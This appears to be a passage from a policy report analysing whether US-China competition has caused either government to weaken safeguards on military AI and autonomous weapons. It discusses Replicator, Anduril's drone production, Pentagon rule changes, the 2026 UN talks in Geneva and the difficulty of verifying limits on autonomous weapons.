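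Even clear evidence of Chinese public opinion on this question would be a poor guide to the views of the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA. Chinese leaders can ignore public opinion more easily than American politicians, who have to face voters who may want to match a rival's weapons. Chinese leaders also control much of what their public hears about foreign weapons.

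Chinese officers could also draw opposite conclusions from news of an American drone swarm. One who thinks the PLA is falling behind might see it as a reason to field a Chinese swarm before its tests are finished. Another who has read colleagues' complaints about unreliable AI might decide the Americans are taking a foolish risk and buy more jammers.

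## Did competition with each other cause the changes?

News of a rival's drones can produce opposite reactions, so we cannot infer a government's response from what its rival does. Competition has clearly influenced what the United States builds, and probably what China builds. There is much less evidence that competition has led either country to weaken its safeguards. A change of leadership explains the timing of the main American changes better than China's actions do.

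### Citing, responding and lowering safeguards

People who blame the rivalry for riskier military AI often combine three claims that need different evidence:

1. Each government cites the other when it explains its programmes.
2. Each government changes its programmes in response to the other's.
3. Each government lowers its safeguards because of the other.

Suppose the US Air Force asks Congress for 100 drones and says it needs them because China has them. It may have wanted 100 anyway and mentioned China because Congress pays attention to China. If it would otherwise have asked for only 60, it has responded to China. But even then, it has not lowered a safeguard if all 100 go through the same tests as earlier drones.

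### The Third Offset and China's AI plan

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what officials called the Third Offset strategy. In two earlier "offsets", the United States had tried to make up for an enemy's larger forces with better technology, using nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had long-range missiles that could threaten American bases and ships. Robert Work, Hagel's deputy, wanted to regain the advantage partly through autonomy and through machines that work alongside people. The United States was therefore responding mainly to China's missiles rather than its AI. Directive 3000.09, then two years old, stayed in force.

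Chinese military writers studied the strategy closely. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan that described AI as a new focus of international competition. The plan's goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It included using AI to support military command, but most of it was about the economy. The American strategy may have prompted the plan, but so may AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council also wanted China to be able to assess the safety of AI by 2025, so on paper it was adding safeguards, though mainly civilian ones.

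Drone swarms from the same period look like a clearer case of action and reaction if they are dated by announcement rather than by flight. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), which appears to be a version of the report by Frenkel and colleagues, describes a Chinese supplier flying 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai in 2016. The Pentagon announced a swarm of 103 in January 2017, but it had flown them in October 2016, before the air show opened, so the flight was not a response to the Chinese display. A Chinese company flew 119 drones in June 2017. The numbers show only that the swarms grew.

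### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, announced the Replicator drone programme on August 28, 2023, and promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her as saying that this would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Defense Innovation Unit (2023), the Pentagon office that led the work, gave the same reason in November 2023.

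Replicator is good evidence that the United States both cites China and responds to it. But Hicks was responding to the size of China's forces. If China had given up military AI and kept its ships and missiles, she would have had nearly the same reason to want the drones.

Replicator aimed to increase quantity and speed. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' Plan To Build On Existing UAS Programs* (Everstine) suggests that the goal was to accelerate or enlarge existing programmes, since Replicator needed no new funding or legal authorities. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands by the August 2025 deadline. Officials gave MeriTalk a more favourable account, saying that thousands more were on contract.

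It is less clear whether Replicator affected safety. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defines "attritable" systems, such as Replicator's drones, as comparatively low-cost ones that the Pentagon accepts a greater risk of losing. This deliberately increases one kind of risk, but losing a cheap drone over the sea harms nobody. Safeguards for people would be weaker if the Pentagon also accepted a higher chance of hitting the wrong target, and there is no public sign that it did. It had revised Directive 3000.09 seven months before Hicks's speech and did not publicly relax it for Replicator.

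The magazine Responsible Statecraft cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the systems suffered from glitches and were hard to integrate. These faults could mean that the Pentagon rushed and chose immature drones. But it also missed its target by a wide margin, which suggests that it was not willing to deliver drones regardless of their quality.

### After the Beijing parade

On September 3, 2025, China paraded drones designed to fly with fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's, according to The Indian Express, and pushed American companies to go faster. In March 2026, Anduril began building a similar aircraft, the YFQ-44A, or Fury, at a new factory in Ohio. A defence official said production had started three months early as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

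The programme began before the parade. Anduril had announced the factory in January 2025 and planned to start production there in July 2026, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). The aircraft first flew in October 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory*, so Anduril must have designed it well before the parade. The parade could explain why production started three or four months early, but not why Anduril developed the aircraft or planned the factory.

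Even those months have competing explanations. Anduril's co-founder Matt Grimm told Stone (2026), in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*, that the company designs for easy manufacture. It uses aluminium instead of titanium, techniques from the recreational boat industry and an engine from a business jet. WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) reports that Ohio's governor credited the state's business climate. Both men gave explanations that served their own interests, and the defence official may have done the same.

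The parade did not clearly change the number of aircraft either. Military Times reports a first batch of 100 to 150 aircraft and a long-term goal of 1,000, but does not say the Air Force raised either figure because of China.

The order of events gives some reason for concern about safety. Production began about four months before the Air Force first fired a missile from one of these aircraft, in July 2026. The missile was inert and the target was simulated. Building aircraft while testing continues can lock in faults, as critics of the F-35 complained. But an aircraft that has left the factory is not yet in service, and the Air Force says a human operator still makes any decision to use weapons. The general in charge of its operational testing said exercises with the aircraft could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". An auditor would have to compare the test plan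 from before September 2025 with the tests the Air Force had run by the time it fielded the aircraft to show that the parade weakened testing.

### When American rules changed

The United States has both tightened and loosened its safeguards on military AI since January 2018, when the Pentagon's defence strategy named China and Russia as its main competitors. Every administration since then has treated China as a rival. If competition with China drove the changes, the safeguards should have weakened as that competition grew.

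| Date | Change | Direction | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Ethical principles for AI | Stricter | Trump, first term |
| May 2021 | Tenets of responsible AI | Stricter | Biden |
| January 2023 | Principles added to Directive 3000.09 | Slightly stricter | Biden |
| May 2025 | Staff cuts at the operational testing office | Looser | Trump, second term |
| January 2026 | Order to accept "imperfect alignment" | Looser | Trump, second term |

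The staff cuts came more than three months before the parade, so they cannot have been a response to it. The Pentagon's leadership explains the changes better than the president's party alone, since a Republican administration adopted the 2020 principles. Hegseth took office in January 2025 and made both of the loosening changes in the table.

Trump's second administration has also replaced Biden's AI policies outside weapons programmes. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's policy on AI for national security. The replacement still requires systems to be reliable and controllable, so some safeguards remain. A general preference for fewer rules would lead to changes like these across government, whereas fear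 of China's armed forces would lead to them mainly in the military.

DeepSeek surprised American competitors with a strong AI model in January 2025, which could be evidence that the rivalry became closer that year. Several of the arms-race models predict more danger when a gap narrows, so a closer race would support blaming the rivalry for the changes. But in his January 2026 strategy, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Hegseth wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries", so he either thought the United States was ahead or wanted readers to think so.

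The change of leadership and the rivalry could also have worked together. Hegseth may have been more willing than his predecessors to relax rules to compete with China, in which case a calmer relationship would have given him less reason to do so. If a successor restores the older approach while China continues its buildup, leadership mattered more, but if successors from both parties keep Hegseth's approach, rivalry becomes a better explanation.

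### Ukraine, American wars and commercial AI

If the war in Ukraine caused the changes, armies everywhere should have bought cheap drones and defences against them after 2022, whether or not they compete with China. Much of what the Pentagon has done fits this pattern. CNAS's *For Replicator to Work, the Pentagon Needs to Directly Help with Production* (2023) describes Replicator as building on lessons from Ukraine to prepare for a conflict in the Indo-Pacific. Replicator's second phase, announced in September 2024, focused on defences against drones. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", and he pointed to cheap computing and commercial manufacturing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* uses Ukraine as its main example, where drones cause an estimated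 70 percent of Russian casualties.

The Pentagon may have learned how to use cheap drones from the war in Ukraine, and China was a reason to want thousands that could operate across the Pacific. Comparing the United States with Germany and Poland, which are also rearming but are not preparing to fight China, could help separate the two influences. If those two countries shortened weapons tests as much as the United States did, American planners' fear of China would be less likely to explain the shorter American tests.

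America's wars also explain some of its interest in AI. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped create Project Maven in 2017, recalled that the military had collected more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could make sense of. He needed AI for that problem regardless of what China was doing. A photograph on a Belfer Center page about Replicator shows that the United States sent a squadron of one-way attack drones called LUCAS to the Middle East in late 2025. The drones closely resemble Iran's Shaheds, so in this case the Pentagon seems to have copied Iran rather than China. But Hegseth issued the January strategy before the 2026 war with Iran started, so that war cannot explain it.

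If progress in commercial AI caused the changes, rules should change when companies release better products. The order to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release fits this explanation well. Hegseth described the military's AI race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, so in his account the pressure comes from American companies. Suppliers also benefit from faster buying and have reasons to lobby for it. But lobbying doesn't explain the dispute with Anthropic well, because the Pentagon was trying to remove limits that the company wanted to keep.

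Domestic politics can keep production going even if the military threat fades. According to WVXU, Anduril secured $310 million in grants for its Ohio site and could receive more than $450 million from a tax credit, and it has promised 4,008 jobs. The factory can build about 150 aircraft a year, so it could finish the first batch in about a year even if Anduril won every order. After that, the company and Ohio's politicians will want more orders. That explains pressure to build more aircraft, but not to skip tests, because a crash could threaten the jobs.

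Congress and Hegseth both face competition from China, but they have not reached the same conclusion about rules. Liang reported that the Senate committee that wants more autonomous weapons also wants to write the review of those weapons into law. Competition may push American leaders to build more, but they still have a choice about safeguards.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The most direct evidence that rivals' AI could weaken an American safeguard comes from a manual on how the military chooses targets. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter anticipates systems in which AI, rather than a person, starts an action and a person monitors it. It says American forces "may require" completely autonomous systems because of the speed of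 future war and adversaries' advances in AI.

This goes further than Replicator because the Pentagon cites its rivals' progress as a reason to reduce human control, not just to buy more drones. It closely matches the example in which two armies give up human approval because each fears being slower than the other.

But the chapter is about the future and does not remove a current check. It refers to adversaries in general. The officers who wrote it also called for clear ethical guidelines and expanded the guidance on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff said the revision drew on exercises and war games and took several years. If so, some of the work probably began under Biden, and a change of leadership is a weaker explanation for the manual than for the January strategy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The manual shows that American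 planners are prepared to give up a safeguard because of their rivals, but it does not show that they have done so.

### Does talk of a race lower the threshold?

Scharre warned that a mistaken belief in a race could shorten testing. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further and argue that companies and AI safety organisations use talk of a race to justify lower standards. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of the AI industry. Their argument runs as follows:

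1. Engineers can decide whether a system is safe enough only if they have a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Under the strictest level of one engineering scale, for example, a safety system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times that someone needs it.
2. During the Cold War, elected representatives, regulators and experts worked out thresholds for nuclear power, even though the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union.
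3. Nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI. AI developers have filled the gap with general benchmarks and with "red-teaming", in which testers try to get harmful answers from a model. Neither shows how often a system will fail at a particular military task.
4. Supporters of rapid adoption say that the United States must move quickly to stay ahead of China, so the military accepts systems that older standards would have rejected.
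5. Enemies can exploit the faults in these systems, so the United States may end up weaker.

The Cold War example shows that a country can compete fiercely and still create safety standards, but those standards were for civilian nuclear power stations. The same rivalry led the American military to accept considerable danger with its weapons. Bombers on airborne alert crashed while carrying nuclear bombs at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968.

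Hegseth's case for accepting "imperfect alignment" fits Khlaaf and West's argument well. Abou-Elias and Hartung make a similar complaint in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. They trace the Pentagon's faith in technology to the Second World War, and recall that the "electronic battlefield" of sensors in Vietnam did not produce the revolution generals expected. If that faith is as old as they say, the Pentagon might be rushing AI even without a Chinese rival.

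Khlaaf and West mostly show that people who talk about a race also favour looser evaluation. They criticise a Pentagon task force on generative AI for testing general capabilities and then handing over to a "Rapid Capabilities Cell". But they do not identify a system that failed an older standard and went into service because of competition with China. AI companies also differ more than Khlaaf and West's argument suggests. The race arguments they cite include an article co-written by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose company later refused to drop its limits on military use.

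As with Hegseth's memo, officials' talk of a race with China is evidence that rivalry caused the changes only if they believe it. Officials who use the race as an excuse could justify the same changes by citing Russia or wasteful bureaucracy if China held back.

### The risk of delay

Supporters of faster fielding can reply that China's build-up is real, whatever companies say about it. American intelligence agencies cannot see everything inside the PLA, but they can count ships, missiles and drones shown in parades. A military that waits for perfect software may have to fight without it, and a weaker American force might make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Khlaaf and West discuss these drawbacks of testing much less than the dangers of haste.

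The strength of this reply depends on how soon a war might come. In an example with invented numbers, a drone has a 20 percent chance of containing a fault that makes it useless in battle, and six months of extra tests would reduce this to 5 percent. The chance of a war after those six months is 20 percent. The table shows the chance of having to fight without a working drone.

| | 2% chance of war in the next six months | 5% chance of war in the next six months |
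|---|---|---|
| Field it now | 4.4% | 5% |
| Finish the tests | 3% | 6% |

Fielding the drone now is better than finishing the tests only if the chance of an early war is above about 4 percent. The example leaves out civilians a faulty drone might kill, which would favour testing, and faults soldiers might find and fix in use, which would favour fielding it now. American officials have said that Xi wants the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A planner who treats 2027 as the likely date of a war will put the chance of an early war much higher than one who treats it as a deadline for training and equipment.

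Rivalry could make war seem close and so lead a careful government to cut tests. But this argument applies only to weapons that would matter in that war, so it is a poor justification for weakening review across the whole Pentagon. A larger testing office might let the military finish the same tests sooner.

### China's own timetable

Chinese leaders are less open than American ones about competing. The government denies taking part in an AI arms race, and a spokesman for its embassy in Washington told The Indian Express that China wants "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. PLA writers do hope that AI will help defeat a stronger opponent, presumably the United States, but this doesn't show that a particular American programme changed what the PLA did.

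China's long-term plans explain much of the timing of its changes. In 1997 Chinese leaders set out three stages of military modernization, ending in the middle of this century. The Communist Party announced a major reorganization of the PLA in November 2013, a year before Hagel's speech on the Third Offset. In October 2017 Xi brought the date for basically completing modernization forward to 2035, and in 2020 the party added a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. China also timed its 2025 parade to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War.

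The United States influenced these plans. Its victory over Iraq in 1991 alarmed Chinese commanders and convinced many of them that they needed high-technology forces. But modernisation prompted by American precision bombs in 1991 is not a response to American AI, and American restraint on autonomous weapons might not have slowed it.

The other explanations apply to China as well. The PLA could have learned about cheap drones from the war in Ukraine, as the Pentagon did. It also could not have requested DeepSeek's models before the company existed, so commercial progress explains the timing of those requests even if no American action prompted them.

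Researchers could use Replicator to test whether American actions affected China's. In 2023 Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts thought the American drones could put pressure on Beijing. The PLA procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues collected cover 2023 and 2024, so they could be compared before and after Hicks's speech in August 2023. A jump in requests for swarms or defences against them within a few months of the speech would suggest a response, especially if requests for unrelated software did not rise. A steady increase over both years would fit better with the PLA following its own timetable.

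Even a sharp jump would show only that the PLA had changed what it wanted to buy, not that it had lowered its safeguards. No public Chinese order cites an American programme as a reason to relax safeguards.

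## Why have the two governments not agreed on limits?

If both governments would rather hold back but doubt that the other would, we would expect them to seek promises that each could check, but there is little public sign of this. The United States and China have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On other military AI, the United States has gone from writing voluntary rules to refusing to sign them, and China supports a treaty on autonomous weapons without saying when. Diplomats may hide what their governments want, so this record is only moderate evidence on the fourth test, which is whether both governments would rather hold back together than rush ahead together.

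### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A government that let software launch a nuclear missile by itself would break this promise.

The statement does not cover the steps that lead up to the decision. For example, software could identify a flash on a satellite image as a missile launch, estimate the number of warheads and recommend a response, which a president with only a few minutes to think then approves. The software may have determined the decision even though a person made it. The statement also leaves out conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces, such as underwater drones that follow submarines. It does not define human control or provide a way to check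 that either side keeps its word.

The two leaders could agree on the statement because neither gave up anything he wanted. The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a person involved in critical decisions about nuclear use. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling its army, so it has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, and Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the party and the regime as well as to international security. In the two-player game, this is the case where an accident would do so much damage that neither government rushes, whatever its rival does. The statement shows that the two governments can write down an interest they share, but it is poor evidence that either would give up an advantage if the other did the same.

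The United States may not be willing to agree to limits that go much beyond the launch decision. In 2025 a UN committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American vote did not contradict the 2024 statement, because that statement covers only the final decision and those systems include much more.

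### Who signed what

In February 2023 the Biden administration published a political declaration on military AI. The State Department described it as "non-legally binding guidelines" on best practices, including legal reviews of weapons (The Washington Times, 2023). That same month the Netherlands hosted the first of three summits on the responsible use of military AI. The others were in South Korea in 2024 and Spain in 2026.

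| Document | United States | China | Countries endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summit, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | About 60 |
| American declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | Nearly 60 by late 2024 |
| Second summit, September 2024 | Yes | No | More than 60 |
| Third summit, February 2026 | No | No | 35 of 85 attending |

None of these documents is binding, so a country that signs one risks little if a rival ignores it. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes the third document as an attempt to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice. A draft with more demanding commitments may lose signatures even if no government has changed its mind about the principles.

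In 2024 the United States signed a set of voluntary principles and China declined, so China was not copying an American refusal. The Biden administration was willing to sign without Chinese reciprocity, which makes China's refusal a weak explanation for the American refusal in 2026. The change of administration is a better one, particularly as Hegseth had told the Pentagon a month earlier to treat slowness as the greater danger.

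In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The United States and Israel joined the same three countries in voting against it, but China did not, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

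### What the United States and Russia cut in September 2026

The CCW talks in Geneva have come closer to detailed rules than the summits have. An expert group open to the convention's 128 member countries met for 30 days over three years to draw up "elements" of a possible agreement. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the elements are not binding.

The Dutch chairman circulated a revised draft on September 3, 2026, the day before the talks ended. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript, shows that South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package. The chairman had already dropped one disputed paragraph.

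American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, The Washington Post reported on September 26. The newspaper cited documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The two delegations removed:

- a requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack
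- a provision on ethical considerations

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version no longer mentions explainability, traceability, design or development. It also refers only to the law of war, while the draft had covered all international law. The United States and Russia weakened the safeguards on human control, but countries still agreed that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and they kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

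A government might have opposed the review of targets for reasons unrelated to rivalry. A weapon that must wait for a person to check its target is no longer autonomous, so a rule covering every target would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons. Fakti describes the deleted clause as covering only certain targets, which would have been a narrower limit. A military that wanted to keep such weapons would have had a reason to object to either rule, whatever enemy it expected to fight.

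It is harder to see why the United States would object to "reliable", since Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests and efforts to minimise failures. One possible reason is that American lawyers feared critics would later use a new standard to call an attack illegal. The chairman acknowledged that some delegations did not recognise certain terms in the draft as agreed terms in the law of war. If so, the United States would have been trying to avoid liability rather than to field unreliable weapons, though civilians would still have less protection.

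Washington prefers guidelines to a treaty and says that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia, India and Turkey take a similar view. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and two others said that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to support it. The hardening would have come after Hegseth's January strategy, but one diplomat's impression is weak evidence of when the position changed and doesn't show why.

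The American argument that existing law is sufficient does not depend on China, because it would make a new treaty unnecessary even if everyone obeyed it. Russia's delegate went further a week after the talks, saying that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages, according to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments that wanted restraint but feared cheating would be more likely to complain that the draft lacked inspections.

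### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal treaty negotiations before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection could have stopped the proposal.

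Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that over the next two years the expert group may recommend making the result a binding protocol. Any member can block that recommendation as well.

In September the United States' delegate called for the talks to continue under a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and voluntary exchanges about how countries apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. The delegate said these exchanges would build confidence and increase transparency. They could show rivals that the Pentagon takes its reviews seriously, but a government that wanted to postpone a treaty could make the same proposal. Austria had already argued that more deliberation would not settle the remaining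 disputes.

### China's support for a treaty "when conditions are mature"

China attracted less attention in Geneva, where its delegate in September briefly welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to a security conference in Singapore in May 2026, repeated this position. He also said China opposes developing or using lethal AI weapons that lack human control, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*.

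Neither statement explains what would make conditions mature. China may be waiting for the United States to accept limits too, as a government in a stag hunt would. It may also have noticed that it can support a treaty without giving anything up while the Americans and Russians block one.

China's other choices lend some support to the less flattering reading. The ban it has proposed is so narrow that it would not cover a drone that can be recalled, and China declined to sign the broader documents of 2024 and 2026. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend while presenting China's proposals for rules on it, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). That remark is weaker evidence, because a government can want rules for a technology it considers unstoppable.

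### The dialogue announced in September 2026

In direct talks, the two governments do not have to satisfy 128 countries. Before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents, Lonergan reports. The Chinese account mentions continuing a dialogue on AI and affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". This wording is broader but vaguer than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

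The two accounts use different names for the subject, so the channel's purpose is uncertain. An escaped commercial model would presumably count as an incident. It is less clear whether a Chinese drone firing on an American boat would, since perhaps neither side would think of it as "superintelligence". The White House promised another exchange by November, but on November 6 Lonergan still described it as upcoming.

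Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no verification or enforcement and would not restrain AI development in either country. She considers them confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. In an encouraging example from the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, without limiting the size of either navy. Both kept competing, but they shared an interest in avoiding collisions.

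Unofficial talks have explored more specific limits. Researchers from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met since 2019, and their ideas include rules for nuclear command, human control of weapons and a hotline. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out an American and a Chinese view of steps towards acceptable uses of AI in national security. Agreement between scholars shows that people in both countries can accept the same text, but the scholars do not have to give up any weapons.

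Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a different limit in a lecture at Tsinghua. Scientists would define critical technical thresholds, and governments would agree not to cross them for a time. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Geiss considered a global convention unrealistic for now and hoped the United States and China would discuss his idea. Such a moratorium would restrict both governments much more than the nuclear statement did, because they might have to hold off on developing something they wanted.

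### Software that inspectors cannot easily verify

A promise that a person will approve every drone attack is much harder to check than a limit on nuclear warheads. Under New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a missile.

1. Inspectors visit a base and see that an operator must press a button before the drone can fire.
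2. They ask to examine the software. The host hesitates, because the code could reveal how to jam or deceive the drone.
3. The host finally agrees, and the inspectors find nothing wrong.
4. After they leave, an engineer installs an update that removes the button.
5. Satellite photographs show the same drones in the same hangars.

A tamper-resistant log on each drone could record approvals, but few militaries would give a rival the records of their operations. Some limits are easier to verify. A navy can see how close armed drone boats come to its ships, so an agreement to keep the boats a certain distance away would need little inspection.

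The value of imperfect inspection depends on which game the governments are playing. In the earlier stag-hunt example, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to rush. Suppose it thinks the chance is 60 percent. It then runs an inspection that would catch half of all cheats and never accuses an honest rival. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 percent, so the government should hold back.

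In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is not enough to sustain limits. Each side must also fear that if it cheats, the other will find out and abandon its own restraint. The other side would have to detect the cheating soon enough to respond, which is difficult when a software update that breaks the limits takes only minutes.

### Definitions, hotlines and fear of binding only oneself

Disagreement over definitions has been a less convincing excuse since September 2026, when the expert group agreed on a general description of lethal autonomous weapons. The American delegate said such a description had long eluded the group. Disputes remain, and a source told Le Poidevin during the talks that countries were debating the word "lethality" and the section on human judgment and control. A shared description does not settle which weapons to ban. But the agreement suggests that governments can resolve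 questions of wording when they want to, and that some disagreements over terms are really about limits.

American officials have reason to doubt that a hotline would work in a crisis. China suspended several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials may worry that a reliable hotline would make American forces feel safer operating near China's coast. Even an answered call could come too late to stop two groups of automated boats from exchanging fire, although it could help prevent a second exchange.

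Each side may also fear that an agreement would bind only itself. American auditors, journalists and members of Congress might expose a violation by the Pentagon, while the PLA could probably hide one for longer. Chinese leaders may doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it, since the United States endorsed voluntary rules in 2024 and refused to in 2026. An agreement between the two would also not limit Russia.

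This fear explains reluctance to sign a treaty better than it explains the cuts in Geneva. The elements were non-binding, so they would not have forced the Pentagon to give up a weapon while the PLA kept its own. Washington may have expected them to become a treaty later, but it could have refused to join.

### Distrust or a lack of interest?

A government in a prisoner's dilemma should want a binding agreement with strong verification, because voluntary guidelines would not stop its rival from cheating. The United States has instead asked for guidelines and voluntary exchanges. These could be enough in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, but they would also suit a government that wanted to avoid committing itself.

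| Evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nuclear statement of 2024 | Each would keep human control anyway |
| American refusal to sign in 2026 | Little interest in this kind of restraint |
| American cuts to the Geneva text | Little interest, or fear of legal liability |
| China's support for a treaty at some later date | Unclear |
| China's refusals to sign in 2024 and 2026 | Unclear, since its motives are not public |
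| Incident channel of 2026 | A shared wish to avoid accidents, as in a stag hunt |

President Trump's statements suggest that he hopes to win the competition. Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejected global control of AI and meant to keep its technological lead, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. If he expects the United States to win, he may prefer a race to mutual restraint, and the fourth condition for a race to the bottom would not hold. But he was talking about AI in general, and he could want the best models and still welcome a limit on drones that might start a war by accident.

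Each government's willingness to accept limits may also depend on the weapon. Both seem to favor restraint in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and both have some interest in preventing accidental clashes. There is much less evidence that either wants to limit targeting software or drones that it expects to help it win. A specific offer would reveal more about what each side wants than another general declaration. For example, China could propose keeping its armed drone boats several miles from American ships if the United States did the same around Chinese ships. The Pentagon could check compliance with radar, so it could not easily blame a refusal on the difficulty of verifying software.
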